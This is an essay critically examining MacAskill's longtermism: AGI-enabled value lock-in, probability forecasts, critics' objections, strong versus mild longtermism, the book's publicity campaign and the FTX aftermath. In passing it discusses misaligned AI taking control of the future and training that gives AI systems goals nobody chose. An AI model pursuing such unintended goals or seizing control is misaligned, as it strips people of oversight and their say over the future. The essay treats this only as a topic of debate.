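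AGI could remove all of these obstacles. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed specification of almost any set of values perfectly. Institutions run by AI could then pursue those values competently for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. An AI system need not die, because it can copy itself, and a ruler with loyal AI workers and soldiers would not need human cooperation. If one value system came to dominate the world, no outside competitor could force a change.

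The people who control AGI might be tyrants. MacAskill asks readers to imagine Nero or Caligula developing it in ancient Rome, where perhaps a tenth of the population were slaves. He thinks even well-meaning people today could do great damage by locking in values they had never properly examined. For example, AI models are now property. If a society permanently decided that digital beings could be owned, and later ones were conscious, most of the minds in existence might be slaves.

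Control could also pass to misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with what people want. MacAskill counts this as a trajectory change even if the AI kills everyone, because some kind of civilisation would continue and its quality would still matter. Others commonly group such a takeover with asteroid strikes and other causes of extinction.

MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that one of the strongest arguments against his view is that people may converge on moral truth as they do on scientific truth. If so, future generations would discover better ethics anyway, and today's values would hardly matter. He gives this argument some weight but is not optimistic. He knows of nobody who has gained great power and then hired advisers, such as moral philosophers, to challenge their ideology. If lock-in came early, people might also not have time to converge on the truth.

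### A forecast

Longtermists can also affect the far future by preventing extinction. The effects are clearly permanent, with or without AGI, but the loss of trillions of future lives counts against extinction only if neutrality is false. Improving the lives of people who will exist anyway largely avoids that dispute, but longtermists then need a reason to think the improvement will last. For changes in values, that reason is lock-in. Piper says that without lock-in there is little longtermist case for trying to change people's values.

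The third premise therefore depends heavily on a forecast about technology. No ordinary moral belief implies that AGI will arrive, that it will make values permanent or that present values will still be around when it does. In the notes, MacAskill estimates a more than 80 per cent chance that lock-in happens at some point, assuming civilisation survives until then, and a more than 10 per cent chance that it happens this century. He gives misaligned AI about a 3 per cent chance of taking control this century. He stresses that someone could very reasonably hold quite different views, and he expects to have changed some of the numbers by the time the book is published.

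Plant suspects special pleading, since people always seem to think their own time is special. He also notes that MacAskill had argued against the idea in another paper, *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* MacAskill replies that the paper disputes only that this is the most influential time ever, and he thinks the case for its being enormously influential is very strong. The two positions are consistent, because a 10 per cent chance of lock-in this century would be worth acting on even if some later century mattered more. But this doesn't answer Plant's suspicion, which applies to anyone who thinks their own time is exceptional. The best answer is specific evidence about AGI, so the argument again depends on the forecast.

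A lasting change can also be bad, and people who care about posterity can misjudge what would help it. In Victorian Britain, John Stuart Mill and other utilitarians wanted to leave coal in the ground so that later generations would have energy. MacAskill thinks they badly underestimated the reserves and misunderstood the economics, and that following their advice would probably have done harm by slowing industrialisation.

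### Values or control

MacAskill wrote What We Owe the Future partly because, in 2017, some people he respected gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving within five years. He studied their arguments and was not convinced. When the book came out in August 2022, he thought very near-term AGI was possible but was still comparatively sceptical of it, and he expected governments and the public to react strongly as AGI approached. Of his four scenarios for the century, the most likely was a slide towards economic stagnation, at 35 per cent, followed by faster growth, perhaps driven by AI, at 30 per cent. He says in the book that lock-in would matter even if AGI were centuries away, because the values of that time could become permanent. In that case, a change in values made now would also have to survive until then to be locked in.

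Piper thinks these emphases make the book a misleading guide to what longtermists believe. Most of those who work on AI, she writes, put the chance of losing control to it well above 3 per cent. Current training methods give AI systems goals that nobody chose directly or fully understands, which becomes more dangerous as the systems grow more powerful. MacAskill thinks it more likely that people will be able to set the goals but will choose bad ones. If developers cannot give AI systems the goals they intend, the urgent work is technical and their values make little difference, but those values become crucial if they can.

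MacAskill says in his notes that he is much more worried about people locking in bad values than about misaligned AI. He says his biggest disagreement with Ord is about how good the future will be. Ord thinks that if humanity avoids a major catastrophe over the next few centuries, it has about an even chance of achieving something close to the best possible future. MacAskill thinks the chance is much lower, so he sees more to gain from improving values.

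Piper also complains that MacAskill often seems satisfied once he has shown that lasting influence is possible. She calls the founding of the United States one of history's great longtermist successes, but asks how many governments founded with similar hopes later collapsed. Nobody can estimate the odds of success without counting the failures. Work on pandemics at least has concrete goals, such as better protective equipment and testing wastewater for new viruses.

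### Better Futures

MacAskill returned to these problems in a series of essays published by Forethought in August 2025, some written with his colleague Fin Moorhouse. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) treats the expected value of the future as roughly the chance of surviving multiplied by how well things go if we do. If humanity had an 80 per cent chance of surviving and would then achieve 10 per cent of its potential, the expected value would be 8 per cent of that potential. Removing every risk to survival would raise it to 10 per cent, while doubling how well things go would raise it to 16 per cent. The essays conclude that improving our chance of survival and improving the future if we survive are of comparable priority. They also argue that only a narrow range of futures would be mostly great, and that even futures most people would call utopian would miss almost all of what was possible.

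Forethought's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* addresses the objection that the effects of present actions will wash out. MacAskill now looks for effects that depend on which path history takes, last about as long as extinction would, and are predictable. The book's three factors did not include predictability, which is the condition Mill's coal policy failed. In a summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill lists developments that might produce such effects, including institutions enforced by AGI, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space, and the first immortal beings. Several of the developments go beyond AI. He thinks people are fairly likely to develop such mechanisms within our lifetimes.

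Also in 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI capable of research could fit a century of technological progress into a few years. People would then have to make many hard-to-reverse decisions with little time to think. In 2022, MacAskill had told 80,000 Hours that such an acceleration was possible, but he still thought stagnation was the most likely course for the century.

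MacAskill is "not very confident" that the events on his list will happen, but he thinks they are likely enough that trying to steer them is very valuable. He is also cautious about whether anyone can steer them well. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, he writes that the case for this work depends on the concrete actions available, and he expects many of the ideas he offers to turn out "misguided or even net-negative".

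## How much priority follows, and how the book was promoted

### The missing premise

Even if all three of MacAskill's premises are true, it doesn't follow that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Plant shows this with a parody. Philosophers matter, there could be many of them, and we can make their lives go better, but nobody infers "philosopherism", the view that helping philosophers is a key moral priority. The same reasoning would make almost any group a priority.

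MacAskill could answer that there are few philosophers and a vast number of future people, but a tiny chance of helping a huge group may be worth less than a good chance of helping a small one. The argument therefore needs a fourth premise, that effort spent on the far future does roughly as much good as the same effort spent on the best alternatives, such as fighting malaria. Plant complains that the book neither defines "key priority" nor makes this comparison. MacAskill admitted a related omission soon after publication, when a reader pointed out online that the book does not rank its recommendations. He replied that he had written most of the book for people who think it crazy to suppose that anyone can improve the far future at all, and that it would take several more books to tell those who already agreed what should come first.

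### The stronger view

MacAskill had already made the comparison with malaria in academic work. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) consider how societies and individuals should spend money and how individuals should choose careers. They argue that in these decisions, the options close to the best overall do much more good in the far future, starting about a hundred years from now, than before then. Their benchmark for doing good in the near future is distributing mosquito nets, which saves a life for roughly $4,000.

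Their case depends on how many people are still to come. In the smallest of the six scenarios they list, humanity stays on Earth for another million years, with ten billion lives a century, for a total of 10^14 lives. The largest, with digital minds spread across the Milky Way, has 10^45 lives. The big scenarios dominate any average, so even a 0.01 per cent chance that biological humans fill the galaxy adds at least 10^32 lives to the expected total.

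A rough calculation with the smallest scenario shows how little extinction risk would have to fall for spending on prevention to do as much good as buying nets. If costs stayed constant, a billion dollars' worth of nets would save 250,000 lives. If preventing a future life from being lost to extinction is as good as saving a life today, a billion dollars spent on preventing extinction would match that by cutting the risk by one part in 400 million. Good research could plausibly do that, but it is hard to see how anyone could measure it. Greaves and MacAskill argue that their conclusion survives many changes to their moral assumptions, including some about population ethics. They concede that it may depend on how they treat very small probabilities.

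*The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by Greaves and MacAskill, is best known for a passage they later removed. In the first version, from September 2019, they wrote that people evaluating actions can often, in the first instance, "simply ignore" all effects in the first 100 or even 1,000 years, and they treated short-run effects as little more than "tie-breakers". In *The Long, Long, Long Run*, a review of MacAskill's book for the journal *Democracy*, Reich and Manuali report that MacAskill told a journalist that he and Greaves had removed the passage for fear of misleading readers.

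Greaves and MacAskill keep some of the idea in the 2021 version, writing that one can find the near-best options by looking first only at far-future effects. But they add that the good that people can do in the near future is not small in absolute terms. They also allow that mosquito nets might be the best way to help the far future, though they think this unlikely.

### Why MacAskill defends the milder claim

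MacAskill was more confident in the milder claim, and he also had a practical reason for preferring it. He told 80,000 Hours that the difference between the two views hardly matters at present. He guessed that society spends about 0.1 per cent of its resources on safeguarding the long-term future, and said he would be "a very happy man" if that reached 1 per cent. In his view, whether the right figure is 1 per cent, 10 per cent or more could be decided later.

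This practical reason works less well for one person with a fixed sum than for society as a whole, where both views recommend spending more. In the 2019 paper, Greaves and MacAskill imagine Shivani, who has $10,000 to give away and will consider any project. On the strong view, she should give it to whatever does nearly the most for the far future. On the milder view, she can spend it all on mosquito nets and leave the long term to other donors. Effective altruists, the people most likely to act on MacAskill's advice, face this choice all the time, so the two views can easily lead them to different choices.

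The two views could also have different implications for society if spending rose. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, distinguish a minimal longtermism from more expansive versions. The standard arguments concern a few risks, a few kinds of decision and the value of a little extra spending now. They don't establish that the far future should still dominate once society has paid for the most obvious precautions.

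### Whether anyone needs the long term

Other critics thought MacAskill had made the case harder than it needed to be. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in April 2022 that existential risk was a better way to introduce these concerns than longtermism. He reasoned that if a pandemic or an AI system might kill everyone within a few decades, including readers and their children, people would want to prevent that without needing a philosophy of the distant future.

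The journalist Matthew Yglesias made a similar argument later that year in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* He pointed out that the people who worry most about AI think there is a significant chance that it will cause human extinction within 20 to 40 years. That claim is very controversial, but adding that we should try hard to prevent extinction makes it no more controversial. Yglesias compared the situation to that of someone working on mosquito nets who discovers a new malaria parasite that is likely to wipe out humanity. The discoverer would have to convince people that the parasite was real, but it would be a waste of time to convert them to the world view that had led to the work on nets.

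Yglesias is right that people alive now have ample reason to care about preventing extinction, but it is less clear that they have reason to put it first. If only the eight billion people now alive count, a billion dollars spent on preventing extinction has to lower its probability by 1 in 32,000 to do as much good as the same money spent on bed nets. That reduction is more than ten thousand times as large as the one needed in the smallest long-term scenario, though it may still be achievable if the risk is as high as many AI researchers fear. Yglesias mentions that Eli Lifland, who tested the argument in detail, concluded that making existential risk the priority is justified only if future people count.

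Yglesias answers that ranking causes in this way is a little artificial. He thinks AI risk is serious, but if he wrote about nothing else he would bore his readers and help nobody. Meanwhile, he can give a tenth of his subscription revenue to global health. At the time, effective altruists' new money for preventing catastrophes had also not replaced their spending on health.

MacAskill replied to Alexander in August 2022 that longtermism and existential risk both deserved promotion, and that nobody could tell without evidence which would do better. He cited message tests by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, in which the educated public received the two ideas about equally well. "Global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did better as terms than "existential risk". When asked how much the government should prepare for each of about ten risks, people ranked AI last.

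The tests give weaker support to the book's approach than MacAskill suggests. He listed the three most successful messages. One used the Covid pandemic to argue for preparing for other threats to humanity's long-term future, and another warned of the odds that the listener's children or grandchildren would face a disaster. As someone pointed out in reply, both are more about risk than longtermism. The third asked for a good future for "our children's children" and a few generations after them. None of the three mentioned thousands or millions of years, though MacAskill considers that timescale the most distinctive part of longtermism.

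His other argument has held up better over time. He wanted to promote goals rather than particular means, because the best means of reaching a goal can change. If campaigners tell people to eat less meat for their health, people may switch from beef to chicken, which kills more animals. Similarly, someone who cares about AI only because it might kill people now could decide that the risk is small compared with the chance of a blissful, perhaps endless life, and push for faster development. They might also overlook the danger that people keep control of AI and use it to lock in bad values. MacAskill admitted that people who care about the present and people who care about the far future might currently agree on what to do, but he thought this agreement was fragile.

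The danger from AI soon seemed much nearer. In 2023, after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, Plant wrote that AGI now looked like a very present concern. People have less need of the distant future as a reason to act when the danger is near. MacAskill still looks further ahead. In *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures*, an October 2026 podcast episode from Forethought, he and his colleague Mia Taylor discuss the problems other than takeover that people must solve to achieve the best futures.

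### The launch

MacAskill hoped the book would do for future generations what *Animal Liberation* had done for animals. He estimated that he put about three and a half times as much work into it as into his first book, *Doing Good Better*, and his team put in more than he did. After the book was written, Abie Rohrig joined to run the publicity campaign.

The campaign began in April 2022, four months before publication, when the organisers asked effective altruists to order early. On a page titled *What We Owe The Future EA April pre order campaign*, they explained that many bestseller lists count advance orders as first-week sales. They cited a 2004 study in which a place on the New York Times list raised sales by 57 per cent for first-time authors, but by only 13 or 14 per cent on average over a book's first year. They also expected early orders to persuade shops to stock more copies. Amazon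 had run out of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about AI, just as demand was rising. To encourage orders, MacAskill offered video calls to eight randomly chosen people who had ordered.

Most of the publicity came in August:

| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 August | Elon Musk shares MacAskill's announcement, calling the book "a close match for my philosophy" |
| 5 August | The New York Times publishes the essay adapted from the book, which then leads its Sunday Opinion section |
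| 8 August | The New Yorker publishes a long profile of MacAskill |
| 10 August | Time publishes its cover story on effective altruism |
| 16 August | American publication |
| 1 September | British publication |
| 27 September | MacAskill appears on the television programme *The Daily Show* |

MacAskill also gave long podcast interviews, including one to the YouTuber Ali Abdaal. The book reached number seven on the New York Times list of hardcover non-fiction. The newspaper printed a dagger beside the title, meaning that some shops had reported bulk orders. Rohrig explained that organisers had bought copies for people attending MacAskill's events and that university groups had bought them for reading groups, partly so that the publisher would print enough. Rohrig said these copies were a minority of sales but did not say how large a minority.

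Émile Torres, one of the harshest critics of effective altruism, claims the book's promotion budget was $10 million. The appeal for early orders does not mention a budget, so it does not confirm this figure.

Plant found most of the coverage glowing and called it a "media blitzkrieg". MacAskill thought the reception was positive on the whole, though he considered the New Yorker profile mixed. The objections he met were more about Musk's endorsement, the movement's links with billionaires, and utilitarianism than about longtermism itself. Some readers who commented on the New York Times essay were puzzled that he had taken so long to accept something so obvious. Many others were more worried about overpopulation, which suggests they had not absorbed the idea that more people might be good.

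In *Book Review*, Alexander joked that if the point of publishing a book is to have a public relations campaign, MacAskill is "the greatest English writer since Shakespeare". On this theory, the book itself hardly matters, because its function is to put about a paragraph of text in the public mind. For *What We Owe the Future*, that paragraph was the three premises. Few people who came across them in a magazine or on television would have gone on to read the eighth chapter or the appendices.

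### The charge of concealment

Reich and Manuali accuse MacAskill of putting marketing before philosophy. They argue that he either holds the strong view, which is radical and which few people would accept, or holds only the mild one, in which case his conclusions are common sense and don't need longtermism. They conclude that the book is mild because of a concern for branding, and that this can amount to misleading or even deceiving readers. Crary, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, observes that MacAskill defends the weaker view in public and the stronger one in scholarly work, though her criticisms apply to both.

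A 2019 post about terminology offers some evidence of MacAskill's motives. In it, he proposed keeping the plain word "longtermism" for the milder idea. He guessed that most people would find the milder idea attractive, whereas even supporters of the strong view regarded it as unintuitive. He added that widespread acceptance of the milder idea would achieve most of what longtermists wanted.

But it is hard to say that MacAskill concealed the view, because he and Greaves had made their paper freely available three years before the book came out. Their institute also offered a plain-language summary by Thornley, and a version of the paper is now a chapter in the open-access collection edited by Greaves and colleagues. MacAskill distinguishes the two views in an appendix to the book and argues openly for his population ethics in the eighth chapter. Reich and Manuali themselves quote both the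 appendix and the 2019 post. An author may also have honest reasons to defend the claim he is surer of, even if it is the more popular one.

The more serious problem is in the argument. MacAskill needs the missing premise about comparative importance, and the natural way to supply it is to multiply the number of future people by the chance of helping them. Without that calculation, his mild conclusion that the long term is "a key priority" lacks support. But the numbers are so large that a reader who accepts the calculation, together with something close to the total view, will probably arrive at the strong view instead.

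MacAskill can resist the move to strong longtermism by appealing to moral uncertainty, distrust of tiny probabilities or people's special duties to those around them. The last is the most familiar, and the book's first chapter relies on it. Yet in the 2021 paper, he and Greaves argue that strong longtermism about what people ought to do follows on any plausible moral theory, including theories that recognise such duties. He could reasonably be less sure of that argument than of the book's. But the book would have been more candid, and philosophically better, if he had explained in the main text why its reasoning supports nothing stronger than the conclusion on its first pages.

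### FTX and after

The good publicity lasted about three months. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. MacAskill had known Bankman-Fried since 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a student and MacAskill encouraged him to take a lucrative job and give the money away. MacAskill also advised FTX's charitable Future Fund until the day before the bankruptcy filing. By Crary's account, the fund had committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which MacAskill co-founded; $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which he advised; and about $7 million to fellowships, prizes and similar projects at these and other organisations connected with him.

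This damaged MacAskill's standing as a judge of how to do good and gave critics a concrete example of the movement's dependence on very rich donors, but it doesn't affect whether future people count. A paperback with a new foreword came out in 2023. That year, Crary predicted that longtermism was well placed to repair its reputation because it still had plenty of money.

Effective altruism, at least, has recovered much of its public standing, largely through the success of the AI company Anthropic, several of whose early staff and backers had ties to the movement. On 29 November 2026 the Sunday Times of London published an interview with MacAskill, apparently prompted by Anthropic's stock market flotation, in which he looked forward to "a huge unlock of charitable money" over the next year. *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future* (nescio13, 2026), a blog post by a critic of longtermism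 who has no quarrel with effective altruism, called the interview celebratory. According to the post, the interview meant that effective altruists were respectable again, but the interviewer had never asked whether their movement had also helped to cause the danger from AI. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, considers the coming billions a reason for alarm and calls the movement a dangerous cult. MacAskill, meanwhile, was advising wealthy donors to consider letting others decide where their money should go.
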